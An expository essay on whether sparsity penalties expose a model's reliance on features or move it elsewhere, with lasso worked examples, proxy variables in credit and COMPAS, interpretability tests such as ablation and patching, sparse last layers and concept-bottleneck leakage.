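# Whether Sparsity Penalties Make a Model's Reliance on Features Visible or Move It Elsewhere

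## What it means to rely on a feature, and what a sparsity penalty does

A sparsity penalty is a term added to the training objective of a statistical model or neural network so that it uses few inputs, active neurons, weights or connections. Statisticians use such penalties to select variables. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer neural networks into algorithms a person can follow, use them in the hope that a model with fewer working parts is easier to understand. This hope can fail when a piece of information helps prediction, because training may lead the model to keep using it through a route that the penalty does not count.

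Suppose a lender trains a model to predict which applicants will default, and penalises every input the model uses. The trained model gives the applicant's postcode no weight, but does give weight to the addresses of the shops where the applicant pays by card. Because people mostly shop near home, two applicants from different districts with the same income and payment record can still get different scores, and a reviewer who checks the model for postcode will find that it has no weight. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) quotes Barocas and Selbst, who call such duplicates "redundant encodings". Sharma (2026) points out in *Now You See Me Now You Don't* that ZIP codes, surnames and occupations can all carry the same information as a protected attribute such as race.

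Card issuers have used shopping data to adjust credit limits, though rarely. According to ABC News' *'GMA' Gets Answers*, American Express told some customers by letter that it had cut their limits partly because other people who shopped at the same places repaid badly. It then reversed the policy, and maintained that this was never the only reason for a cut. The Federal Reserve Board's *Report to the Congress on Reductions of Consumer Credit Limits* found that 6 of the 175 issuers surveyed had adjusted limits based on this kind of information over three years.

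The case for sparsity is that a model that uses fewer parts has fewer parts to inspect. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained language models with almost all weights at zero. They argue that such a model is "discouraged from distributing concept representations across multiple residual channels", which carry information between its layers. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) adds that a large fraction of the individual weights in such models can be explained, which is not true of ordinary dense models.

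The opposing argument is that training preserves useful information wherever the penalty does not reach. In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) tested SoLU, an activation function designed to give features their own neurons. They found evidence that some features became easier to read while others seemed to be "smuggled through in smaller activations", but they still judged the design an improvement. The two positions are partly compatible, since a penalty could make part of a model's behaviour readable and push the rest somewhere harder to read. But an inspector who sees only the readable part cannot tell how large the rest is.

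### Feature reliance

A feature is a property of the input that a model represents or uses, such as "inside a quotation" or "lives in the northern district". Feature reliance is how much the model's output depends on a feature, and one measures it by changing or removing the feature and observing the output. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, give a version for prediction models, which they call model reliance:

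$$\text{MR} = \frac{\text{expected loss with the variable scrambled}}{\text{expected loss on the original data}}$$

Scrambling a variable means replacing its value with one from an unrelated record, so that it keeps its usual range but no longer helps predict the outcome. The model's reliance on the variable is the ratio of its loss after scrambling to its loss before. A ratio of 1 means no reliance, and a ratio of 2 means that scrambling doubles the loss.

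A sparsity penalty can move a model's reliance from one feature to another without reducing its reliance on the information they share. Let the district be +1 or −1 with equal probability, let the outcome equal the district plus noise of variance 1, and let postcode and shop address each give the district exactly. A linear model with weight ½ on both columns has an expected squared error of 1. Scrambling either column raises the error to 1.5. A penalty on the number of columns in use favours a model with weight 0 on postcode and 1 on shop address (or the reverse, which scores equally well), and the error is again 1. Scrambling postcode now changes nothing, while scrambling shop address raises the error to 3. Swapping in both columns together from another record raises the error to 3 in both models, so the penalty has removed the reliance on postcode but left the reliance on the district unchanged.

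Relocation means that a model still relies on a feature under a penalty, but in a place or form that the penalty does not count. The penalty here counts columns, so it does not count reliance on the district, which is not a column.

Analysts often measure importance another way, by dropping a variable, training again and comparing the losses. In the example, retraining without postcode does not raise the loss because the new model can use shop address instead, yet the half-and-half model does rely on postcode. Fisher and colleagues therefore treat retraining as a test of the fitting procedure and scrambling as a test of one finished model. They also warn that a variable's presence in a lasso model (a linear regression with an L1 penalty, explained below) does not show how much the model relies on it.

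Sharma uses a distinction from earlier work between simple proxies, where a single column is linked to the protected attribute, and complex proxies, where several columns are linked to it together. Scrambling columns one at a time can miss a complex proxy, and even a simple proxy can be hidden by averages. For example, suppose a column is 1 for a few members of a group and 0 for everyone else. The column is only weakly correlated with group membership overall, but a 1 identifies a member with certainty, so a flexible model can treat those few members differently.

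### Present, used and nameable

Three claims about a feature are easy to confuse but need different evidence: that the information is present in the model, that the model uses it, and that a person can name it. To test whether the information is present, researchers train a probe, a small classifier or regression, on the model's internal activations. If the probe can predict the feature, the information is there. To test whether the model uses it, they ablate part of the model's activity, replacing it with zero or with its average. If the output changes, the model uses the information.

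*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026) distinguishes the presence of information from its use in small transformers, the type of network behind current language models. The models were trained on strings of nested brackets, where closing a bracket correctly requires knowing which opening bracket is still unmatched. Three quantities could be read from inside the models: the nesting depth, the distance between brackets in the nesting structure, and the "stack top", which is the most recent bracket still open. A probe could recover depth with a correlation of about 0.67, yet removing the directions that encoded it did not reduce accuracy on the harder versions of the task. Blocking the single attention link from a closing bracket to the stack top cut accuracy on long-distance pairs by 0.967 on a scale from 0 to 1, while blocking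 a random link cut it by 0.014. It would still be too strong to call depth unused, because further interventions suggested that depth and distance help determine where the attention goes.

The reverse mismatch also occurs. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studies image models that count objects. Probes could read the count from certain final-layer activations that no longer affected the answer. Replacing activations in the middle layers flipped the answer, though probes recovered little from them. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) breaks a true/false probe for a language model into smaller features. The features that aligned best with the probe were poor choices for changing the model's behaviour. Features chosen for both their alignment and how active they were flipped the model's answers nearly three times as often.

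Naming a neuron is a further step, typically done by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly and proposing a label such as "inside a quotation". The label may fit the strong activations but not the weak ones, a problem that Elhage and colleagues later acknowledged in their own ratings. A part of a model is legible if a person's interpretation of it correctly predicts what the model does, including on new inputs. "Shop address" accurately labels a column in the lender's data, but a reader who knows only that label will still mispredict what happens to applicants from the northern district.

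### What the penalty does to the numbers

Training with a sparsity penalty minimises

$$\text{task loss} + \lambda \times \text{sparsity measure}.$$

The task loss is the model's prediction error. The number λ sets how much this error can increase in exchange for a sparser result, and at λ = 0 the penalty has no effect. The sparsity measure may cover input weights, internal weights or activations. Developers sometimes set a hard limit instead, such as allowing only one weight in a thousand to be nonzero.

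For the vector (3, −0.5, 0, 0.1), L0 counts the nonzero entries, which gives 3. L1 adds up the absolute values, which gives 3.6. A top-k rule that ranks entries by absolute value keeps the k largest and sets the others to zero, so k = 2 gives (3, −0.5, 0, 0).

L1 also shrinks the entries it keeps. Suppose training replaces each original value a with the x that minimises ½(x − a)² + λ|x|, where the first term keeps x close to a and λ = 0.2. This moves every entry 0.2 towards zero, or to exactly zero if it is closer than that, which turns the vector into (2.8, −0.3, 0, 0). Entries shrink because the L1 penalty rises by the same amount for each unit of size, however large the entry already is. Moving from 3 to 2.99 barely increases the first term and reduces the penalty by 0.002, so some shrinkage always lowers the total. L0 adds the same fixed penalty for every non-zero entry, so shrinking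 an entry without setting it to zero doesn't reduce the penalty, and the 3 stays at 3. Developers use L1 nonetheless because the L0 penalty is flat except for a jump at zero, which leaves gradient-based training no slope to follow.

Halving an activation and doubling the weights applied to it halves the activation's L1 penalty without changing the output. Designers have to prevent this rescaling by other means, such as limits on the weights. Rescaling doesn't affect L0, but L0 counts a nonzero activation only once, however many features it represents.

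### Superposition, and two tools for undoing it

Superposition is the hypothesis that a model stores more features than it has neurons by representing them as overlapping directions. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the underlying additivity with an image model. Adding the model's activations for a picture of an elephant to those for a picture of a pink ball gave something close to its activations for a picture of both.

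Two neurons can store three features in this way if the features point in directions 120 degrees apart, such as (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If only one feature is active, a reading along its own direction gives 1 and a reading along either of the others gives −0.5, which the network can discard by setting negative values to zero. If two features are active together, the reading for each is 0.5 instead of 1. The scheme therefore works well when features seldom occur together, which is plausible for many features of text and images. But it makes individual neurons harder to interpret. The first neuron in the example responds to all three features. A neuron that responds to several unrelated features is called polysemantic, and Elhage and colleagues mention one that fired for cat heads, the fronts of cars, and paws. A monosemantic neuron responds to one understandable feature.

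A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Each unit, called a latent, has its own direction and activation, and a penalty or top-k rule keeps most latents at zero on any one input. A transcoder is a separate sparse network trained to predict a layer's output from its input. It describes what the layer computes, whereas an SAE describes what the activations contain. Nobody knows the true list of features, as Klindt and colleagues note, so researchers must judge these tools by stand-in measures of interpretability.

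### Penalising a model and penalising a description

A penalty on a model changes the weights that produce the output. It can therefore change what the model relies on, for better or worse. An SAE or transcoder also trains under a penalty, but the model it describes stays fixed:

$$\text{penalty on the model:}\quad \min_{\theta}\; \text{task loss}(\theta) + \lambda\, S(\theta)$$

$$\text{penalty on a description:}\quad \min_{\varphi}\; \text{description error}(\varphi;\theta) + \lambda\, S(\varphi), \qquad \theta \text{ fixed}$$

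Here θ stands for the model's weights, φ for the description's weights, and S for the sparsity measure, which may apply to the activations that the weights produce. Optimizing φ does not change θ, so training an SAE on the model does not change how much the model relies on an applicant's district.

The account of the model can change. The district may end up in the description error, the part of the activations that the latents fail to reproduce. A general latent may fail to activate on cases that a narrower latent already covers, which researchers call feature absorption. A transcoder may match a layer's output through a different computation. Relocation in a description therefore means that the reliance stays where it was in the model but is missing from the place where a reader would look for it. Gao and colleagues raise this concern about circuits drawn from learned descriptions, which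 "may reflect the chosen abstractions in addition to the model's true mechanisms".

Penalising the model avoids that objection, but it produces a new model, and a correct interpretation of the sparse model may not apply to the dense model that people use. Gao and colleagues concede that their sparse models are very inefficient and unlikely ever to match the most capable systems.

Experimenters sometimes replace a model's activations with an SAE's reconstruction of them and let the model continue from there. The output then comes from a hybrid of the model and the SAE, and findings about the hybrid apply to the original model only to the extent that the two compute in the same way.

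### The tests and what they can miss

Many of the claims under test concern circuits, which are subsets of a model's parts and connections that are said to carry out a particular behaviour. No single experiment directly measures faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation describes the computation the model performs rather than another computation with the same outputs.

Probing is the easiest test to run, and its main weakness is already clear from the bracket models. A probe can also miss information stored in a form it cannot read. When a linear probe fails to find a feature, for example, a later layer may still extract it with a nonlinear step.

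Ablation comes closer to measuring reliance, but the experimenter has to replace the value it removes with something else. Zero has no special meaning for most parts of a network, and a part may never take that value. The average over a dataset is usually less disruptive, but it preserves any constant contribution, so a part that matters through that constant appears unused. The choice of replacement matters most when researchers keep a supposed circuit and ablate everything else. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), the model's prediction survived this test in 33 percent of cases with zeros and 3 percent with values from other inputs. When the experimenters ablated the circuit's components instead, the results with different replacements differed by no more than seven points.

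Networks also compensate for damage. When an experimenter ablates one component, later components may adjust so that the behaviour partly survives, and *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) notes that the ablated component then looks less important than it was. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) cites work estimating that this compensation restores about 70 percent of the lost effect. These backup components are hard to find by ablating one component at a time. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) scored methods for finding them in the small language model GPT-2, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Single ablations scored between 0.60 and 0.75, depending on the replacement value, while a ranking that took account of other ablations scored at least 0.94. This difficulty complicates the dispute over whether sparsity penalties relocate reliance,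 because a backup is a plausible place for reliance to go.

A circuit can pass ablation tests and still reveal little about the behaviour it is supposed to explain. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits for six tasks in five models. Under one of their two extraction methods, circuits made of whole attention heads and layer blocks were important for more or less all the tasks. Ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 points more than ablating another task's circuit.

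Activation patching replaces a model's activations with those from a run on a different input. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) treats it as the same operation as an "interchange intervention". In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, a researcher saves activations while the model reads "The Louvre is in" and writes them into a run on "The Colosseum is in". If the answer shifts from Rome towards Paris, those activations deal with the landmark. Patching is more precise than ablation because it tests only what differs between the prompts, but it therefore can't detect reliance on properties they share, such as being English sentences about a location.

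The result of a patching test also depends on whether it corrupts parts of a clean run or restores parts of a corrupted one. If either of two parts is enough to produce an answer, corrupting one has no effect, so both look unnecessary. If the answer needs both parts, restoring one has no effect, so both look irrelevant. Running the test both ways catches these cases. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) found that the choice of metric and of corrupted input can also change which parts appear to matter. A successful patch doesn't prove that the model normally works that way, either. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) summarises earlier work reporting that patching a chosen direction can switch on a dormant pathway.

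Causal scrubbing tests a whole hypothesis about a computation. Wherever the hypothesis implies that two inputs are equivalent at some point in the network, the researcher swaps their activations at that point, then checks whether performance holds. A large drop counts against the hypothesis more strongly than a small drop supports it, because errors in different places can cancel on average and the result covers only the tested inputs.

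The remaining option is to test the model on inputs outside the training distribution, which can separate features that the training data kept together. A lender whose customers all shop where they live would need applicants who live in one district and shop in another, and its own records contain no such cases. Sharma and colleagues tested their models on bracket strings that were longer and more deeply nested than those in training. The probes for depth and distance became poor at giving actual values, while attention to the stack top and accuracy both stayed almost perfect, which fits their ablation results. Such a test depends on the experimenter thinking of the right features to separate, and a failure does not show which part of the model is responsible.

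## Sparse linear regression when inputs are correlated

The lasso, a linear regression with an L1 penalty on its coefficients, is the simplest case of a sparsity penalty on a model itself, and it is simple enough to calculate where the model's reliance goes. Tibshirani (1996), in *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso*, proposed it to address two problems with ordinary regression. An ordinary fit often predicts poorly on new data because its coefficients vary a lot from sample to sample. It also gives every input a nonzero coefficient, which makes it hard to see the few with the strongest effects. Two remedies already existed, but each had a drawback. Best-subset selection keeps only a few inputs, but a small change in the data can produce a very different subset. Ridge regression, which penalises the squares of the coefficients, is more stable but sets none of them to zero. Tibshirani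 wanted a method that combined the stability of ridge regression with the readable models that subset selection produces.

For an outcome y, inputs x₁ to x_p and coefficients b₁ to b_p, the lasso minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(y-\textstyle\sum_j b_j x_j\big)^2\Big] + \lambda \sum_j |b_j|.$$

To see why some coefficients end up at exactly zero, suppose one is at zero and we move it by a small amount δ. The first term falls by roughly δ times the covariance between that input and the model's current error, while the penalty rises by λδ. If the covariance is smaller than λ, the move increases the total, so the coefficient stays at zero. Under ridge regression the penalty rises only by λδ², which is negligible for small δ, so almost any covariance is enough to move the coefficient. Tibshirani explains this geometrically. With two inputs, a limit on |b₁| + |b₂| confines the coefficients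 to a diamond whose corners lie on the axes, and the best permitted fit is often at a corner, where one coefficient is zero. Ridge regression confines them to a circle, which has no corners.

### The case for sparse models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues for sparsity where a model's output affects bail, parole or medical treatment. The usual alternative is to train a complicated model and then fit a second, simpler model to explain it. Rudin objects that the second model must be wrong somewhere, since otherwise it could replace the original. A sparse model is its own explanation, because people can keep about seven things in mind at once and a model with that few inputs lets them see how the inputs work together.

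She also denies that sparsity necessarily reduces accuracy when the data consist of meaningful, well-prepared variables. On a project to predict electrical failures in New York City, the algorithms her team tried differed by at most 1 percent on a fixed dataset. The larger gains came from reading the models to find and correct faults in the data.

Her main example is COMPAS, a proprietary risk score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. It uses more than 130 factors, so if clerks mistype 1 percent of the entries, more than half of the forms will contain an error. A rule-learning algorithm called CORELS produced a replacement with three rules. The replacement predicts an arrest within two years if the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences. The two models had similar error rates on data from Broward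 County, Florida. CORELS adds a penalty of λ for each rule, so at λ = 0.01 it keeps a rule only if the rule reduces the training error by at least one percentage point.

Anyone can check that the three rules do not include race. But Rudin notes that age and criminal history correlate with race in all the datasets her group has used. She is criticising the news organisation ProPublica, which approximated COMPAS with a linear model that included race and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. She argues that one model can match another's predictions while using completely different inputs. By the same reasoning, a sparse model can predict an outcome well from inputs that had no part in producing it.

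### An input that replaces the true ones

Zhao and Yu (2006), in *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*, constructed a three-input example in which this happens. In a simplified version without noise, x₁, x₂ and e are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and

$$y = x_1 + x_2, \qquad x_3 = \tfrac{2}{3}x_1 + \tfrac{2}{3}x_2 + \tfrac{1}{3}e.$$

For example, x₁ and x₂ could be the revenues of two shops, y their total, and x₃ a noisy index of trade in the street. The analyst uses the lasso to predict y from x₁, x₂ and x₃.

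The covariances of x₁, x₂ and x₃ with y are 1, 1 and 4/3. When λ is above 4/3, all three coefficients are zero. As λ falls below 4/3, x₃ enters first, with coefficient 4/3 − λ. x₁ and x₂ then each have covariance 1/9 + 2λ/3 with the error. This is less than λ whenever λ is above 1/3, so between 1/3 and 4/3 the lasso selects only x₃. At λ = 1/3, the coefficient of x₃ reaches 1 and the error is (x₁ + x₂ − e)/3, which has variance 1/3, while y has variance 2. The model therefore explains 83 percent of the variance of y using only x₃, which does not appear in the formula for y.

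When λ is below 1/3, the coefficients of x₁, x₂ and x₃ are 1 − 3λ, 1 − 3λ and 3λ. The remaining error is λ(x₁ + x₂ − e). Its covariance with each of the three inputs is λ, which is the lasso's condition for inputs with positive coefficients. So as λ decreases from 1/3, x₃ stays in the model until λ reaches zero and there is no penalty.

| λ | Coefficients of x₁, x₂, x₃ | Variance explained | Rise in squared error when x₁ is scrambled | Rise when x₃ is scrambled |
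|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0, 0.33 | 39% | 0 | 0.89 |
| 1/3 | 0, 0, 1 | 83% | 0 | 2.67 |
| 0.2 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.6 | 94% | 0.48 | 0.96 |
| 0.1 | 0.7, 0.7, 0.3 | 98.5% | 1.12 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 100% | 2 | 0 |

A small exchange shows why x₃ is so persistent. Start from the exact model, with coefficients 1, 1 and 0. Take 2δ/3 from each of the first two and give δ to the third. The absolute coefficients now add up to δ/3 less than before, because one unit of x₃ does the work of 4/3 units of the others. The exchange also introduces an error of δe/3, but this adds only δ²/18 to the first term of the objective. For any positive λ, a small enough δ saves more in penalty than it costs in accuracy. (Feature absorption in sparse autoencoders involves a similar saving, with one latent doing the work of two.)

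The outcome depends on the penalty being L1. An L0 penalty of λ per input would select x₁ and x₂ with coefficients of 1 for any λ below 1/9, and x₃ alone for λ between 1/9 and 8/9. Zhao and Yu attribute the problem to the lasso's shrinkage, which pulls the coefficients of the true inputs too far towards zero, so that the lasso adds a correlated input to compensate. They mention a fix by Osborne and colleagues, which uses the lasso to shortlist inputs and then searches the shortlist for the best subset. In the example, a λ below 1/3 would put all three inputs on the shortlist, and the search could then drop x₃.

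At λ = 1/3, the model's reliance on x₁ has moved to x₃. Scrambling the x₁ column doesn't change the predictions, but the model still responds to the first shop's takings through x₃. If those takings rise by 1 and the street index follows, x₃ and the prediction both rise by 2/3.

### When the lasso finds the true inputs

Zhao and Yu's irrepresentable condition separates the cases where this happens from those where it does not. Call the inputs that appear in the true formula relevant and the rest irrelevant. Regress an irrelevant input on the relevant ones, give each resulting coefficient a plus or minus sign according to the sign of that relevant input's true effect on y, and add them up. The total must lie strictly between −1 and 1 for every irrelevant input. In matrix form,

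$$\left| C_{21}\, C_{11}^{-1}\, \mathrm{sign}(\beta_{(1)}) \right| < 1,$$

where C₁₁ holds the covariances among the relevant inputs, C₂₁ those between irrelevant and relevant inputs, and β₍₁₎ the true coefficients of the relevant inputs. With a fixed number of inputs, and apart from a technicality about how close the total may come to 1, the condition is both necessary and sufficient for the lasso to find the right inputs with the right signs as the sample grows.

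In the example, regressing x₃ on x₁ and x₂ gives coefficients that are both 2/3. Both true effects are positive, so the total is 4/3 and the condition fails. More data would not help, because the problem is in the covariances. If y were x₂ − x₁, the total would be 0 and x₃ would never enter, even though its correlations with x₁ and x₂ would be the same. Zhao and Yu tested both kinds of case with noise and 1,000 records. With true coefficients of 2 and 3, the lasso selected x₃ first and never dropped it. With −2 and 3, it selected the true inputs at a suitable λ.

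The condition always holds if no two inputs have a correlation as large as 1/(2q − 1), where q is the number of relevant inputs. This limit is strict, at 1/3 for two relevant inputs and 1/9 for five. Zhao and Yu also generated random covariance matrices for 32 inputs. The condition held for 83 percent of the matrices when 4 inputs were relevant, but for only 1.3 percent when 16 were. Covariance matrices from real data do not look like random ones, so these figures are at best a rough guide. The condition is also hard to check in practice because it depends on which inputs are relevant, and that is usually what the analyst is using the lasso to find out.

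### Selection that changes with the sample

Correlated inputs also make the selection unstable. Zou and Hastie (2005), in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*, observe that the lasso tends to keep one input from a highly correlated group, and that the choice is more or less arbitrary. When inputs are identical, the solution is not unique. In the lender's data, every split of the same total weight between postcode and shop address has the same error and L1 penalty. Real columns are rarely identical, but when they are close, chance variation in the sample can determine which one the lasso keeps.

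A mild case appears in Tibshirani's worked example, which uses Stamey and colleagues' data on prostate cancer patients. The lasso selected three of eight clinical measures: cancer volume, prostate weight and whether the cancer had invaded the seminal vesicles. Tibshirani then refitted the model to 200 resampled versions of the data. The middle 90 percent of the coefficients for prostate weight included zero, so a reader of the original fit would have been too confident in its selection of prostate weight.

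Zou and Hastie's elastic net adds a penalty on the sum of squared coefficients to the L1 penalty. Splitting a weight of 1 equally between two identical columns gives a sum of squares of ½, while putting it all on one column gives 1, so the new penalty favours sharing. For columns that are similar but not identical, they prove that the gap between the coefficients shrinks as the correlation approaches 1, provided the coefficients have the same sign. They had genetics in mind, where a study may measure thousands of genes in fewer than 100 samples and researchers want to see every gene in a relevant group. The lender's reviewer would also benefit, because postcode would now have a visible weight beside shop address, although the model would be longer.

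Stability selection, a method of Meinshausen and Bühlmann, guards against reading too much into a result that one sample produced by chance. As Fisher and colleagues describe it, the analyst repeats the fit on many perturbed samples and at several penalty strengths, then looks at which inputs are selected repeatedly.

Neither the elastic net nor rerunning the lasso on resamples settles what a selected input stands for. In the three-input example, the elastic net gives x₃, the irrelevant input, a positive coefficient at every setting that selects any input, unless both penalties are removed. On large resamples, the lasso would select x₃ at every penalty strength between 0 and 4/3 but x₁ and x₂ only below 1/3, so x₃ would be the most stable of the three.

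### Accurate models that rely on different inputs

All of these methods still end with one model or one list. Fisher and colleagues look instead at all the models in a chosen class whose loss is within a small margin of a reference model's. They call this a Rashomon set, after the film in which four witnesses give different accounts of the same event. Model class reliance is the range from the lowest to the highest reliance on a variable within the set:

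$$\Big[\min_{f \in \mathcal{R}(\epsilon)} \mathrm{MR}(f),\; \max_{f \in \mathcal{R}(\epsilon)} \mathrm{MR}(f)\Big],$$

where MR is the ratio of scrambled to original loss and ℛ(ε) is the set of models within a margin ε of the reference. If the top of the range is low, no accurate model in the class relies much on the variable. If the bottom is high, every accurate model has to. Correlated inputs produce wide ranges, because a model can get the same information from either. In the three-input example, a limit of 1/3 on the squared error admits both the exact model, which does not use x₃, and a model that uses nothing else and has a reliance ratio of 9 on it.

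Fisher and colleagues applied this to COMPAS scores from Broward County, using a flexible class of models to predict the score from five variables. For race and sex together, the range was 1.00 to 1.56, so scrambling them raised the loss of any accurate model by at most 56 percent. For age, number of priors and whether the charge was a felony, it was 1.77 to 3.61. They conclude that race and sex had somewhere between no role and a modest one. That inference assumes some accurate model in their class relies on these variables as much as COMPAS does. It also depends on grouping priors with age and charge rather than with race, and they acknowledge that prior misdemeanour convictions may act as a proxy for race because arrest rates differ between racial groups.

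A variant of the measure, conditional model reliance, can expose this kind of substitution, but only if x₁ and x₂ were recorded. It scrambles an input only among records that match on the other inputs, so it removes only the information that the input alone carries. In the lasso fit at λ = 1/3, ordinary scrambling of x₃ raises the loss ninefold. Scrambling x₃ among records with the same x₁ and x₂ changes only e, which is unrelated to y, and leaves the loss unchanged. The model therefore uses x₃ only for the information it shares with x₁ and x₂. With continuous data, exact matches are rare, so the analyst has to add assumptions.

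Rudin is right that the coefficients of a sparse linear model show truthfully which inputs the fitted model uses. They do not show what those inputs stand for or which inputs produced the outcome, and this matters when the correlations between inputs change. If the street index stops tracking the two shops but keeps the same variance, the squared error of the model with a coefficient of 1 on x₃ rises from 1/3 to 3, which is worse than always predicting the average, even though its coefficients stay the same. In this example, a reader at least knows what each input is supposed to measure, unlike in a sparse last layer whose inputs are features that a network has learned.

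## A sparse last layer on top of a dense network

Most image and text classifiers end in a linear layer, which scores each class with a weighted sum of the activations of the last hidden units. This layer has the same form as the regressions above, but its inputs are unnamed features computed by a trained network. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, applied a sparsity penalty to this layer and left the rest of the network unchanged. The sparse layer replaces the original one, so the penalty acts on the model that makes the predictions.

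### Fitting and reading the sparse layer

One of the networks Wong and colleagues used was ResNet-50, an image classifier with 2,048 units before the last layer. For ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, that layer has about two million weights. They recorded the units' activations on the training images and rescaled each unit to mean 0 and variance 1. Without rescaling, a unit with large activations would need only a small weight, so its penalty would be small. They then fitted a series of new last layers with the elastic net, lowering the penalty step by step to go from an empty layer to a dense one. They chose the sparsest layer whose accuracy was within 5 percent of the best.

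On ImageNet, replacing the dense last layer with a sparse one that used only 20 to 30 units per class lowered accuracy from 74.0 to 72.2 percent. Accuracy fell further on a set of ten kinds of scene, from 83.3 to 77.4 percent. In classifiers that detect abusive comments using the language model BERT, fewer than ten units per class were enough, and on one of these tasks the sparse layer was more accurate than the dense one.

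Looking only at the largest weights in a dense last layer, instead of using a sparse one, can be badly misleading. In classifying film reviews as positive or negative, the dense layer's top five units alone gave 53.1 percent accuracy, barely above chance, while all the other units gave 91.3 percent. In the sparse layer, the top five gave 90.4 percent and the rest 50.9 percent.

Wong and colleagues used Amazon Mechanical Turk to test whether people could predict the model's behaviour. Each task showed an annotator five units that the layer used for some class, with their weights and pictures of what activates them, but not the name of the class. The annotator then chose which of three photographs best matched the class, and was correct if the model gave that photograph the highest probability. Across 1,000 tasks, annotators were right 63 percent of the time with the sparse layer and 36 percent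 with the dense one, where guessing would give 33 percent. However, five units are a sizeable share of what the sparse layer uses for a class and a tiny share of what the dense layer uses, so the gap may reflect how much of the model the annotators saw as well as how understandable the units were.

Another study found that for over 30 percent of the sparse layer's errors on ImageNet, setting a single unit to zero corrected the answer. Annotators saw misclassified images beside pictures of the top unit for the wrong class and the top unit for the right class, without knowing which was which. They judged the wrong class's unit to be the better match 60 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent when a random unit took its place. So people could often see the cause of the model's error in the image.

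The most persuasive evidence for the method comes from a BERT model that its developers had trained not to treat mentions of religion, nationality or sexuality as signs of a toxic comment. Wong and colleagues fitted a sparse last layer and made word clouds showing what activated its units. Identity words no longer appeared as evidence of toxicity, but they made up 43 percent of the word clouds for units that counted against it. The debiasing had reversed the model's reliance on these words without removing it. Adding "christianity" to the end of toxic sentences changed the sparse model's prediction to non-toxic 74.4 percent of the time. It did the same to the original dense model 62.2 percent of the time, so the dense model had this dependence too, although it would have been hard to see in its last layer.

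The penalty limits only how many units a decision uses, and a single unit can respond to many properties of the input. At the extreme, a network could compute the entire score for a class in one unit, and the last layer would need only one weight for that class. Wong and colleagues fit the layer to a finished network, so their penalty cannot push the network towards this, but the units it selects may already be polysemantic. The labels are also uncertain, since they come from the inputs that activate a unit most strongly. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that these inputs are often hard to interpret for standard image networks, and they took their main examples from networks trained to resist adversarial changes to the input.

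### Concept bottleneck models and leakage

Concept bottleneck models address the naming problem by choosing the names in advance. In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), one network predicts concepts such as "bone spurs" from an X-ray, and a second model predicts the severity of arthritis from the concept scores alone. If the network wrongly reports bone spurs, a doctor can set that score to zero and get a new prediction.

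Developers can train the two parts in three ways. In independent training, the second part takes the true concept labels as input. In sequential training, it takes the trained concept network's scores instead. Joint training fits both parts together, minimising the error on the final task plus a multiple of the error on the concepts.

Leakage occurs when a concept score carries information that its name does not cover. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, give the example of telling cats from dogs using only the concepts "fur" and "tail". Cats and dogs both have fur and tails, so yes-or-no answers cannot separate them. Suppose the concept network gives cats 0.64 for fur and 0.61 for tail, and gives dogs the reverse. The last step can subtract the tail score from the fur score and multiply by 100, which gives 3 for cats and −3 for dogs.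 A logistic function then converts either result into a 95 percent probability for the correct animal. A person reading the scores would see only that each animal probably has fur and a tail.

Joint training favors this arrangement. If both scores were 0.625 for every animal, the model could only guess the class, with a cross-entropy loss of 0.69. Moving the scores to 0.64 and 0.61 cuts that loss to 0.05 and raises the total loss on the two concepts by only 0.0006.

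Rounding the scores to yes or no reveals the leak, because they all become 1 and accuracy drops to chance. Replacing the scores with the concepts' true values has the same effect here, since both true values are also 1. Another test is to swap the named concepts for random ones. If the model's accuracy doesn't drop, that accuracy is not evidence that the named concepts matter.

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021) tested for leakage by training models to grade arthritis from X-rays through a single concept. For comparison, an "oracle" given the concept's true value had a typical error between 0.59 and 0.80 grades, depending on the concept. The jointly trained models had errors between 0.44 and 0.50, so their single score must have carried other information as well. The best of them did almost as well as a joint model with all ten concepts,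 which had an error of 0.42. Independently trained models performed much like the oracle.

Margeloiu and colleagues conclude that independent training may be the only kind that works as intended, but it does not settle how the network computes a concept. They used saliency maps, which estimate how much each part of an image affects a score, on models that identify birds. According to the maps, even with independent training, the score for "wing pattern" depended on the whole bird and the score for "leg color" did not depend on the leg. Margeloiu and colleagues caution that saliency methods may not be suited to this use. If the maps are right, the network may be inferring leg color from other parts of the bird, just as a regression can use one column in place of another that is correlated with it.

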